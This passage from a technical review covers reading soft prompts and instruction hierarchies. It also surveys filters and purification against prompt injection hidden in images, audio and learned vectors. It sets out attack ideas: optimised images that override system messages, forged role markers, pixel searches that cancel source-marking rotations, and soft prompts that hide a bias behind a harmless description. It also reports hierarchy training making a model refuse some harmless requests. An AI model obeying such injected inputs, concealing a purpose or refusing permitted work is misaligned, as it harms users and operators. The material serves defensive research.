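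$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} -\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big),$$

using the probabilities that a version of GPT-2 gives to the words. If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and a random list of words a high one.

In the main experiment, searching directly for prompts made of real tokens avoided the problem of faithfulness. The best five-token prompt for sorting film reviews was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with an accuracy of 81%. Adding a small reward for low perplexity produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which scored 71%. Rewarding only low perplexity produced "Site Style Set Style :", which scored 50%, the same as chance.

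Patel and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. The evidence for that is thin, because the prompts hardly became more readable. They contained more common words but still had nothing to do with films. Low perplexity means a text is predictable, and a repetitive list of menu items is predictable too. The experiment also does not show that a clear five-word prompt written by a person for this task would do worse than the garbled ones.

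### Making a model describe its own soft prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model write a description instead of looking for replacement tokens. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the same model twice.

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save its internal vectors at one layer.
2. Run it again on a text that lists several other classification tasks with their labels and ends in a row of x's, one for each soft vector.
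3. At a chosen layer of this second run, overwrite the internal vectors of the x's with the saved ones. Then let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the soft prompt as a task, it should continue the list with a description of that task. Given a soft prompt for film reviews, Llama 2 7B wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every label. Descriptions generally became more accurate as the soft prompts did, and longer soft prompts were easier to describe.

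Some descriptions may have left out details because the soft prompts never encoded them. For the five-point film ratings, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". When the model used those soft prompts, it labelled half of the "terrible" reviews as "bad".

InSPEcT needs the right pair of layers, one to copy from and one to copy to. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 possible pairs, and Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that most produce nonsense. They found good pairs by comparing the output with the known answer, which isn't possible when the soft prompt's meaning is unknown. When they chose a pair using 50 training examples and applied it to new classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels.

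One of those soft prompts sorted sentences by musical instrument. InSPEcT described it as identifying whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text, which is one of the example tasks that the method gives the model. The model evidently copied from the examples and used nothing from the vectors.

### A translator trained for the purpose

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a separate model to do the translation. They had made the soft prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, and they fine-tuned a copy of that model on pairs of soft prompts and descriptions. This required many soft prompts, so they generated 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels, and trained 20 vectors for each.

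On tasks held out from training, the translator named 80% of the labels, but it also named some that did not belong. For the instruments, it listed all five and added harp, cello and banjo. It often named the right labels even when the soft prompt performed poorly. With one soft prompt, the model classified only 41% of sentences correctly, yet the translator gave all five labels. This goes against Ramati and colleagues' finding that weak soft prompts are harder to read. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the vectors may encode the right task while the model fails to carry it out.

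A second translator covered a wider range of tasks, including summarising and writing questions. To check its descriptions, the researchers used them as prompts and compared the model's answers with the correct ones. The answers scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L with the descriptions and 0.70 with the soft prompts, so the descriptions kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

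The 32% figure understates how well the translator works. The true task descriptions scored only about 0.24 in a check on the training tasks, so a perfect translation might not have scored much higher than the translator's 0.22. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples can learn the expected wording and format of the answers, which a short description may omit. But the 0.22 is the score of the best of ten descriptions, chosen by trying each on examples of the task. An inspector who has only the vectors couldn't make that selection, and in a comparison without it the translator scored 0.18.

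The translator's mistakes are also harder to spot than InSPEcT's, which often look like gibberish. For the five-point film ratings, the general translator produced a fluent instruction to classify sentences as invitations, requests for a retweet, or other information.

Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learns what a task is but not how the soft prompt makes the model solve it, because its training descriptions never covered that. A soft prompt that sorts job applications might rely on the applicant's experience or postcode. The translator would presumably produce the same description in either case.

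### Vectors trained to fill a gap in a sentence

Asking the model directly what a soft prompt means tends to fail, partly because the soft prompt also affects the answer. Maher took four vectors that made Gemma 3 4B respond in Spanish and put them before a question about their meaning, and every description came out in Spanish. With the vectors for "Be concise", the descriptions included "Rewrite" and a confused sentence about summarising the initial instruction.

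Maher then changed the training by putting the vectors in the gap of a sentence such as "Be ___", "Act ___" or "You should ___", instead of always at the start of the input. The sentence varied from step to step. The vectors had about the same effect on behaviour as before, but the model now described those for concise answers as "Be concise" and those for Spanish answers as "Speak in Spanish".

Maher also examined the internal features that each prompt activated, using a tool that splits a model's activations into recognisable concepts. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The vectors trained at the start of the input activated five of these. The vectors trained in a gap activated 36, including features for brevity and summaries, which is a clear improvement but still leaves more than 90% of the features unmatched.

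The descriptions became less reliable when no written instruction existed. For vectors that produced the style of a brooding literary narrator, the descriptions included a reasonable instruction to emulate the novelist J. G. Ballard, but also one to become a conduit for the voice of "Iaeb Jagthos", a name that appears to be made up.

Placing vectors in their usual context can help a model describe them, even without special training. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, asking the model about arithmetic soft prompts alone produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the numbers 53 and 93 followed the vectors, as lists of numbers had in training, the model described one soft prompt as an instruction to add them and another as an instruction to multiply them. Since the numbers were the same, the difference must have come from the vectors. But one soft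 prompt solved 96% of additions, and the model still most often described it as a task about continuing a sequence.

An inspector can try any soft prompt in different contexts, but Maher's method also requires the gap in the sentence to be there during training. The method therefore helps developers make readable vectors but doesn't translate existing ones. The evidence for it comes from one small model and three targets.

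### General-purpose readers of activations

Other tools are meant to read any internal vector of a model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. The researchers trained oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples each.

One problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem and also notes that answers can be vague or invented. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that two earlier methods did no better than a model with no access to the activations. A soft prompt has no text to reconstruct, so a correct answer about one would be more impressive but also harder to produce.

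*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced natural language autoencoders. One model turns an activation $h$ into a description, and to check the description, a second model turns it back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions that make $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ small, so it needs no examples of correct descriptions.

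*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the share of the activation recovered at about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. It argues that this does not make the descriptions true, because the measure compares the reconstructed vector with the original and does not check the description's claims. A code shared by the model that writes the description and the model that reconstructs the vector could score as well as an accurate description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related decoder whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers still extracted information from the same activations more accurately, which suggests that a description can identify an activation without fully conveying what it contains.

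*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested attributes that a model may pick up from a text without mentioning them, such as the age of a blog's author or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3 8B answered more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions must have carried real information.

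These results concern activations from ordinary text. Soft prompts can produce very different activations. At one middle layer, the reconstruction error of Maher's feature tool was about 50 times as high for the ordinary "Be concise" vectors as for random tokens. A reader trained on text may do poorly on such activations, and a fluent answer would not reveal this.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) converts the activation at each image position into vocabulary words, using attention heads that normally read text in images. These words can describe what a patch depicts. An image optimised to make a model answer in Spanish would be much harder to translate this way, because it need not depict anything related to Spanish.

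### What a working description proves

One way to check a description is to use it as a prompt. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) call this plug-in evaluation in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added an invented word to Gemma 3 4B's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, always in a request such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then asked the model a dozen questions about the word, and a second model summarised the replies as an instruction. The table shows how far the word and the instruction each moved the model's behaviour from its default towards that of the training examples.

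| Trained behaviour | Learned vector | Written description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions scored 83% on average, but a description can score well and still mislead a reader. One of the model's synonyms for the vector that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to four. Yet few people would guess from "lack" that the vector makes answers short. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

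The description for wrong answers has the opposite problem. Its instructions were to reply with random words or character strings, cut answers short and include spelling mistakes, which made the answers even more wrong than the training examples. But the score measured only wrongness, so it could not show whether the learned vector also produced random strings.

A description may also work for reasons unrelated to the vector. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had a model describe the objects in training pictures while its soft prompt was active, then condensed the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 out of 100 on object detection, level with the best purpose-built method of prompt search. The same procedure without the soft prompt produced a written prompt that scored 12.2, so nearly all of the value came from looking at the pictures. Including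 the soft prompt improved results on ten datasets and worsened them on the other ten. Anyone running a plug-in test without this control would have credited the vectors with the whole score.

Even with a control, the test shows only that a description is enough to produce the behaviour measured. A complete description would make the model behave as it does with the vectors on every request, including untested ones. Suppose some vectors make a model answer in Spanish and also recommend a particular bank to anyone who asks about mortgages. The description "Respond in Spanish" would pass a plug-in test on general questions. The omission would show up only if someone asked about mortgages and compared the model's answer with the vectors to its answer with the description.

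The available comparisons suggest that written descriptions of learned vectors lose information. When the researchers moved their object-detection soft prompts to a newer model, the vectors did better than their written descriptions on 18 of 20 datasets, even though the vectors had been trained for a different model.

### Vectors whose maker does not want them read

Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt disadvantages a minority group, but its nearest tokens read as a harmless description of the task, which the company shows to its customers. The customers test the prompt on a few applications and don't notice the bias, perhaps because none of the applications came from the affected group. The experiments with GPT-2 show that at least the harmless translation would be easy to arrange.

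Researchers have tested only one of these methods, nearest-token projection, against vectors trained to defeat it, and it failed. The studies of InSPEcT, the trained translator, sentence gaps and invented words used vectors whose makers weren't hiding anything, so they don't show how well those methods would work if the makers were trying to hide something.

Asking the model itself is probably the weakest of these methods, because the vectors influence everything the model writes, including its account of them. A maker could train the vectors to produce an innocent answer to that question, as with any other behaviour. Training in a sentence gap depends on the maker's cooperation. A separate translator is harder to influence, since the vectors do not control its other inputs or its weights. But it has been trained only on soft prompts that did what their descriptions stated, so it has not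 been trained to report a hidden purpose. A maker with a copy of the translator could also check in advance what it would write.

Ramati and colleagues provide the best evidence that a description can expose something undeclared. They trained soft prompts on a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words happen to go with certain answers, so models can use those words as shortcuts. They then used InSPEcT to elicit descriptions of the features each soft prompt relied on, and these words appeared more often in the descriptions as training went on. Soft prompts whose descriptions contained such a word also tended to produce biased answers, while the others showed no bias on average. However, nobody had tried to hide the shortcut, and the researchers found the pattern by counting across many soft prompts, using a list of suspicious words they already had.

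Activation oracles also work better when the auditor knows what to look for. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested oracles on models fine-tuned to hold a secret word that never appeared in their output. The oracles identified the word more accurately when they scored a list of candidates than when they answered freely. Their stated numerical confidence was not useful, but agreement among twenty separate answers was a reasonable guide to whether an answer was correct. Answers can still agree and be wrong, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports. An auditor who suspected the mortgage recommendation could include the names of banks in the list of candidates, but one with no suspicion would have to ask an open question and could not treat a harmless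 answer as proof that the vectors were harmless.

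## Instruction hierarchies when the instruction is not text

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that a command planted in a web page should fail even if nobody notices it. This training developed around typed text and may work less well on optimised images and sounds, because a model can refuse an instruction only if it recognises that it has received one.

### How developers build a hierarchy

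Chat software joins the developer's system message, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of tools such as web search into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each part begins. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, argued that models nonetheless often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. It compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The paper proposed a fixed order of priority instead, with system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last.

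Training has to cover harmless instructions as well as conflicting ones, because a model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless. If a user asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, the model should comply, since the request doesn't contradict the dealer. To create such examples, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come in the system message.

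For conflicts, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. If $s$ is the system message, $r$ the legitimate request and $i$ the conflicting instruction, the supervised part of this training amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_0(\cdot \mid s, r)} \log P_\theta(y \mid s, r, i).$$

This reverses context distillation by training the model to act as though a present instruction were absent. If ignoring the instruction left the model with nothing to do, it was trained to refuse. For web browsing, Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in a search result was illegitimate and trained a second model to write injections that confused the first.

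Applying the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo improved its resistance to system message extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety training, improved by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Ordinary training data have a similar effect, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), because they include many chat logs in which models nearly always obey the system prompt. The paper concludes that correct labelling has become a security requirement, since models give more weight to anything under a privileged label. Some attacks exploit this by forging role markers inside tool output. By the same reasoning, a host that lets a client insert embeddings into the system message, as vLLM can, gives those embeddings the highest rank regardless of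 what they encode.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that published training methods distinguish only three or four ranks of instructions, and proposes a method for five.

### Where an image ranks

Wallace and colleagues worked only with text and left images and audio to future research. But they compared their trained model with one that only received a system message explaining the hierarchy, and that message ranked instructions in images or audio below the user's messages and above text from tools. The trained model resisted attacks far better than the one that relied on the message.

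That ranking mixes up an instruction's source with its format. A user may photograph a handwritten list of instructions and want the model to follow it, while a picture on a web page comes from whoever controls the page. Under that ranking, a command in the web page's picture would outrank the same command in the page's text, although the same stranger wrote both.

OpenAI's public policy for its models, the Model Spec, is stricter. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an early version that ranks instructions from the platform first, then those from the developer, the user and tools. By default, models must treat any instructions in quoted text, multimodal data, file attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions". This applies even to a note in a user's own photograph, though the user can presumably type a request to follow it.

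OpenAI has revised the Spec several times. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, describes a chain of command that assigns an authority level to each instruction. The latest edition, dated October 29, 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. The rule on multimodal data therefore probably remains in some form.

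A written policy describes what a developer wants, and models may fall short of it. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Training on pictures of instructions

*Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) tests whether training on typed conflicts carries over to images. The researchers started with 7,192 typed examples. Each paired a system message, such as one requiring exactly three paragraphs, with a user request that either fitted the requirement or broke it. A program could check whether an answer had obeyed the right instruction. The researchers then made a second version of the dataset in which the user's request appeared as black text in an image.

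They used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen3-VL on the typed examples, the images, or an equal mixture of both. None of the training examples concerned safety, but the tests used harmful requests in three forms: written in an image, split between an image and typed text, or split in the same way with mirrored writing. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the smaller model, with four billion weights, fully complied.

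| Training | Written in an image | Split between image and text | Split and mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 29.0 | 11.2 |
| None, with a safety prompt | 13.8 | 27.0 | 21.6 |
| Typed conflicts | 9.8 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| Conflicts in images | 8.5 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Mixture | 0.0 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

All the trained models also received the safety prompt. Training on typed conflicts helped when the model could read the request fairly directly, but on mirrored writing the attacks succeeded more often than with no training. The mixture worked best on all three tests. Sansoterra and colleagues found that the gain came from the conflicts between system messages and images, and that including images in the training was not enough by itself.

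Results for mirrored writing were less encouraging on the eight-billion-parameter model. The safety prompt alone reduced successful attacks from 24.3% to 10.6%, but training on the mixture brought them back up to 15.3%. These figures exclude cases where the model misread the mirrored text. The untrained model misread about a fifth of the examples and the trained models less than 5%, so the percentages cover somewhat different sets of attacks.

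All these attacks used words that the model decoded into ordinary sentences. The images also came from the user, and the safety prompt told the model to treat any instructions in them as user input, so the results do not show how the training would affect the model's response to a stranger's image on a web page.

This training could even make such images more dangerous, because in half of the examples the request in the image was compatible with the system message and the model was rewarded for following it. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless instructions in images weakened models' resistance to injected ones. Tests with users' harmful requests would not reveal this weakening. Zhang and colleagues describe their image defence as a hierarchy of channels, in which text loses authority when it appears in an image.

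Developers' own tests also need to distinguish attacks by users from attacks by third parties. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 was better at resisting direct prompt injection, in which the attack comes from the user. An agent that browses the web mainly has to resist attacks from third parties, so this result is weak evidence about images on web pages. Academic work, such as the banking tests by Zhang and colleagues, provides more relevant figures. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's permissions and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations. These controls can work even if the model fails to recognise an injected instruction.

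### When there may be no request to refuse

To resist the words "respond in Spanish" in a screenshot, a model has to read them, recognise them as an instruction and attribute them to the page instead of the user. Hierarchy training gives it practice at this. An image optimised to raise the probability of Spanish words may work without the model representing a request for Spanish, in which case the model may have no instruction to attribute or refuse.

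An optimised image could override a system message if hierarchy training doesn't discount the image as it would a typed request. Suppose that influences on the choice of language add up as log-odds, where zero means that Spanish and English are equally likely. A system message requiring English contributes −4, and a typed request for Spanish normally contributes +5. Hierarchy training reduces the typed request's contribution to zero because it conflicts with the system message, so the total stays at −4 and the probability of Spanish is 2%. An optimised image that also contributes +5 but escapes the discount raises the total to +1 and the probability of Spanish to 73%. Real models may not combine influences this way.

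Some directives do not resemble requests. For example, one of Phute and Balakrishnan's images for reducing sycophancy may only make a different answer more probable.

No published experiment seems to have tested the idea directly. Such a test would give a model with hierarchy training an optimised image that conflicts with its system message, then check both what the model does and whether it internally represents the image as an instruction. Existing attacks show only what the model does. The image from a Discord user that led an agent to overwrite a file, and the sound that made Qwen2-Audio transcribe speech when the typed request was for a translation, both overrode what the user wanted. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes another attack that alters only the image. In each case, the model may have recognised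 a command and wrongly obeyed it, or acted without recognising one.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether models process optimised inputs as they process ordinary instructions. Melamed and colleagues could distinguish optimised garbled prompts from readable ones by the model's activations, even though the outputs were similar, so an optimised input can produce the same behaviour through different activations. Luo and colleagues found that activations for the same task converged whether images or text had specified it, so an optimised image might produce the same activations as a typed instruction. But the instruction hierarchy depends on the model representing that a request came from someone without authority, and a model can represent the task without representing that.

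An instruction in an image can also move up the hierarchy if the model repeats it in its own output. Bagdasaryan and colleagues optimised images that made a model state an instruction in its first reply and follow it afterwards. Wallace and colleagues proposed ranking the model's own outputs above tool outputs, so an instruction in an image returned by a tool would gain authority once the model stated it. The instruction would then be readable text, and the model could in principle notice that neither the developer nor the user had asked for it.

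The training objective does not require the model to recognise an instruction. The conflicting instruction $i$ in the formula could be an optimised image, and the target could be the model's answer to an ordinary picture. A model trained on enough such examples might learn to ignore these images without identifying any request in them. However, attackers with access to the weights can optimise new images after training ends, and these may differ from the ones the developer used.

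### Marking the source in the vectors

In an ordinary chat model, the word "ignore" has the same embedding in a system message as in a web page. The model has to work out the source from the markers around the text, which may be thousands of tokens away. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, proposed marking every token instead. Their method learns one extra vector for each of four sources, namely the system, the user, outside data and the model's own output, and adds it to the embedding of every token from that source:

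$$x_m = e_m + s_{h_m}.$$

Here $e_m$ is the embedding of the token at position $m$, and $s_{h_m}$ is the vector for its source.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 and 13 billion weights. When the training data contained no attacks, the models resisted an average of 50.6% of injections with special tokens alone and 66.4% with the extra vectors. When the training data contained attacks, resistance to familiar types was already above 99%, and resistance to variants that placed the injected text differently rose from 82.9% to 90.3%. The researchers tested only single exchanges and report that the method gave limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

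Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead of adding a learned vector. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a).$$

If one pair of numbers in the embedding of "ignore" is (3, 1) when the word appears in an instruction, it becomes (−1, 3) when the word appears in a web page. The two versions have the same length and are at right angles, so later layers can easily distinguish them. The rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to adapt to it.

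To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. Compared with special tokens and a prompt explaining the two roles, the rotation improved the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Although the training data contained no attacks, the average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another benchmark. Not every model benefited on every test, and one version of Llama 2 became slightly more vulnerable to injections of an unfamiliar type.

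Wu and colleagues' method brought no consistent improvement in this comparison. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instructions from data at each layer, and with either method the classifiers were perfectly accurate at the first layer. In deeper layers, their accuracy with the added vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, but it fell less with the rotation. This may explain the difference in results, although the two studies also used different training data and tests.

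An experiment with ASIDE suggests a way to test whether a model recognises an optimised image as an instruction. Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to detect whether text was an instruction. It flagged 39% of the tokens in commands injected into data in the ordinary model, and 15% in the model with rotation. Someone could apply a similar classifier to a model given an image optimised to imitate a prompt. If the image changed the model's behaviour but the classifier did not flag it, that would be weak evidence that the model had not represented a request, because the classifier was trained on text and missed most of the tokens even in typed commands.

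Both papers report experiments on text only. Marking image vectors would be simple, since software can rotate or add to any vector from the projector. The mark would show the model where an image came from, even if the model recognised no instruction in it. But the model would still have to learn from suitable examples which effects an image may have. For example, a photograph should influence a description of its contents but not the language of the answer.

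Attackers might also be able to cancel the mark. Suppose the pair (3, 1) strongly affects the model when it arrives unrotated. To produce it from data, an attacker needs an input whose vector is (1, −3) before the rotation. The vocabulary probably contains no such word, so a typed attack would fail. But pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker with the model's weights could search for an image that the encoder and projector turn into something close to (1, −3). Such an image may not exist, but finding one could make the attack considerably more effective. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected commands unrotated embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often. Models such as Qwen3-VL also add image features at later layers, where a mark applied only to the input would not cover them.

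### Soft prompts that strengthen the hierarchy

Operators can also use learned vectors to make a model follow the hierarchy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five vectors to be placed before the whole input of a frozen model. Half of the training examples contained injected commands. The targets were the undefended model's responses to the original requests without injections, so training pushed the vectors to make the model ignore the commands and otherwise answer as before. Developers who don't need the protection can leave the vectors out.

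On the largest benchmark, with 31,000 cases, the vectors reduced the average success rate of injections on four models from about 27% to 0.24%. This was about as good as changing the models' weights, while defences written in words left the average above 11%. The vectors hardly changed the models' usefulness on general requests. Written defences found by automated search reduced usefulness much more in some cases. On Llama 3 8B, one such prompt blocked all the simple injections in one test, but in another test it cut the share of comparisons the model's answers won from 50% to 1%.

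The vectors were about 100 times as large as ordinary token embeddings, so no written prompt could produce similar ones. Starting from random numbers worked better than starting from the words of a security instruction, contrary to the usual advice for soft prompts. With a single vector on Llama 3.1 8B, a learning rate of 0.1 cut the attack success rate from 69% to 0.5%, while a rate of 0.01 had no effect. Placing the vectors at the end of the input blocked every attack but ruined the model's answers.

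Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the vectors and used gradients to choose tokens that would overcome them. These attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time without the defence and 48.8% with it, though the rate with the defence was still 73.6% on Qwen2.5 7B. This result is more relevant to optimised images than the 0.24%, because the attacker adapts the input to the model. Images may be even harder to defend against, since pixels are easier to optimise than tokens. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the vectors only on text. They designed them to protect against malicious data, so the defence does not cover users who try to misuse the model.

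## Checking images, audio and vectors for instructions

A host can also inspect inputs itself rather than rely on the model to ignore bad instructions. Some checks examine text, some examine or alter the pixels and sound, and others read the model's activations. The earliest checks, those on text, usually take the least compute, but they cannot find an instruction that contains no words.

### Text filters and fluency scores

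A text filter checks the tokens of an input before the model acts on them. Some filters look for wording typical of attacks, and others use a second language model to classify the input. A fluency filter computes perplexity and blocks text that is too improbable. It can catch the garbled strings that automated searches produce, but not a fluent instruction such as "Respond in Spanish". None of these filters can check a soft prompt, because it has no tokens.

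In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested a perplexity filter after setting its threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless examples in a validation set. On new data, it flagged 33% of harmless texts and missed 67% of the prompt injections. When the attacks were in images, the filter received only the accompanying text and missed all of them.

Asking a capable model for a verdict works better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, compared five filters on 991 malicious texts of the kind web agents read. The best was PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless texts. It caught 96% of the instructions in one set of web pages but under 1% of those in pop-ups, where other text surrounded the instruction, and none of the texts that steered an agent without stating an instruction. When the researchers rewrote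 one set of attacks to be harder to detect, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

### Reading the words in pictures and recordings

Text recognition turns words in an image into text that a filter can examine, and transcription does the same for speech. The filter can judge only the words these steps produce. If a photograph optimised to act as an instruction contains no words, text recognition correctly returns nothing, and the filter has nothing to flag.

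Liu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a program captioned product photographs and text filters examined the captions. Attackers had altered 298 photographs to influence the captions, but only 94 of the resulting captions contained an explicit instruction. One filter, PromptArmor, flagged 38 of those 94 and none of the others, so it caught 13% of the altered photographs.

A vision-language model can, in one step, read an image and judge whether it contains an injected prompt. When asked to do this, GPT-4o flagged 93% of screenshots with malicious comments and 75% of those with malicious pop-ups. It flagged none of 500 screenshots with optimised changes that people would not notice, and 3% of altered product photographs. Its false-alarm rate was 0.2%.

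A combination of five image detectors raised an alarm if any one of them did. It flagged 12.8% of the screenshots with unnoticeable changes and 16.8% of harmless screenshots, so an alarm was no evidence of this kind of attack.

Transcribing audio has the same limitation. A transcript can reveal a spoken command, but a sound optimised to act as an instruction may contain no speech. Such sounds can also cause errors in the transcriber, which is itself a neural network, as the experiments on Whisper showed. An empty transcript therefore does not prove that a recording is harmless.

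### Resizing, noise, compression and denoising

A host can slightly alter every image, rather than look for instructions, in the hope of breaking any optimised pattern. Suppose an optimiser has raised one pixel's brightness by 8 and lowered its neighbour's by 8. Software that shrinks the picture by averaging the two pixels cancels the change, while a letter several pixels thick survives. Adding random noise or compressing the image as a JPEG can also disrupt fine patterns. These treatments take little computation, but they leave written instructions legible and can remove details that the user needs. Trail of Bits showed that resizing can even reveal an instruction that was not noticeable at full size.

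Bailey and colleagues applied random noise and JPEG compression to images that made LLaVA output a fixed sentence. Images made with a higher limit on pixel changes generally resisted noise better. The most resistant images contained recognisable shapes and kept working under heavy noise and compression. The researchers had not optimised any of the images to withstand noise or compression. They call the tests preliminary because they used few requests and only this one type of attack.

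Diffusion purification is a more elaborate treatment. *CoDefend* (2025) describes it as adding a little noise to an image, then using an image-generating network to remove the noise step by step. The network should reconstruct the visible content without the optimised pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested a version called DiffPure, along with JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, on images that made MiniGPT-4's answers positive or negative in tone. They also tested a second set of images with more conspicuous changes. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of positive answers with the positive images, and the second is the percentage of negative answers with the negative images. With unaltered photographs, 18% of answers were positive and 16% were negative.

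| Treatment | Optimised images | More conspicuous images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 33 | 54 / 33 |
| JPEG compression | 23 / 10 | 52 / 26 |
| Gaussian noise | 66 / 32 | 55 / 32 |
| DiffPure | 23 / 11 | 25 / 18 |

Zhang and colleagues write that all three treatments blocked the original images. Their figures support this for JPEG compression and DiffPure, but not for Gaussian noise, under which negative answers stayed almost unchanged and positive ones increased. DiffPure was the only treatment that also worked on the conspicuous images. However, it relies on images resembling those its network was trained on, so a host may have to retrain it for other material.

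Screenshots are a difficult case because they are large and full of small text. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies most of the purifiers it tests to overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels to keep the screenshot's original resolution. Defences must be tested against attackers who know how they work, and this study includes such attackers. For each page, it scores each defence on the attack that does best against it.

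A host can also use transformations such as flipping or compression to detect attacks, since these may change the encoder's vectors more for an optimised image than for an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues compared the vectors for each image with those for its altered copies. On MiniGPT-4 the average cosine similarity was 0.86 for ordinary photographs and 0.61 for optimised images. On LLaVA the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the scores overlapped so much that the test would be of little use.

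JailGuard, another detector, compares the answers a model gives to several altered copies of an image. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it flagged 5.4% of screenshots with unnoticeable optimised changes and 5.0% of harmless screenshots.

### What certified robustness guarantees

Most defences have only test results behind them. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter a system's decision. The usual method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would give the winning answer, the vote cannot change within a radius of

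$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

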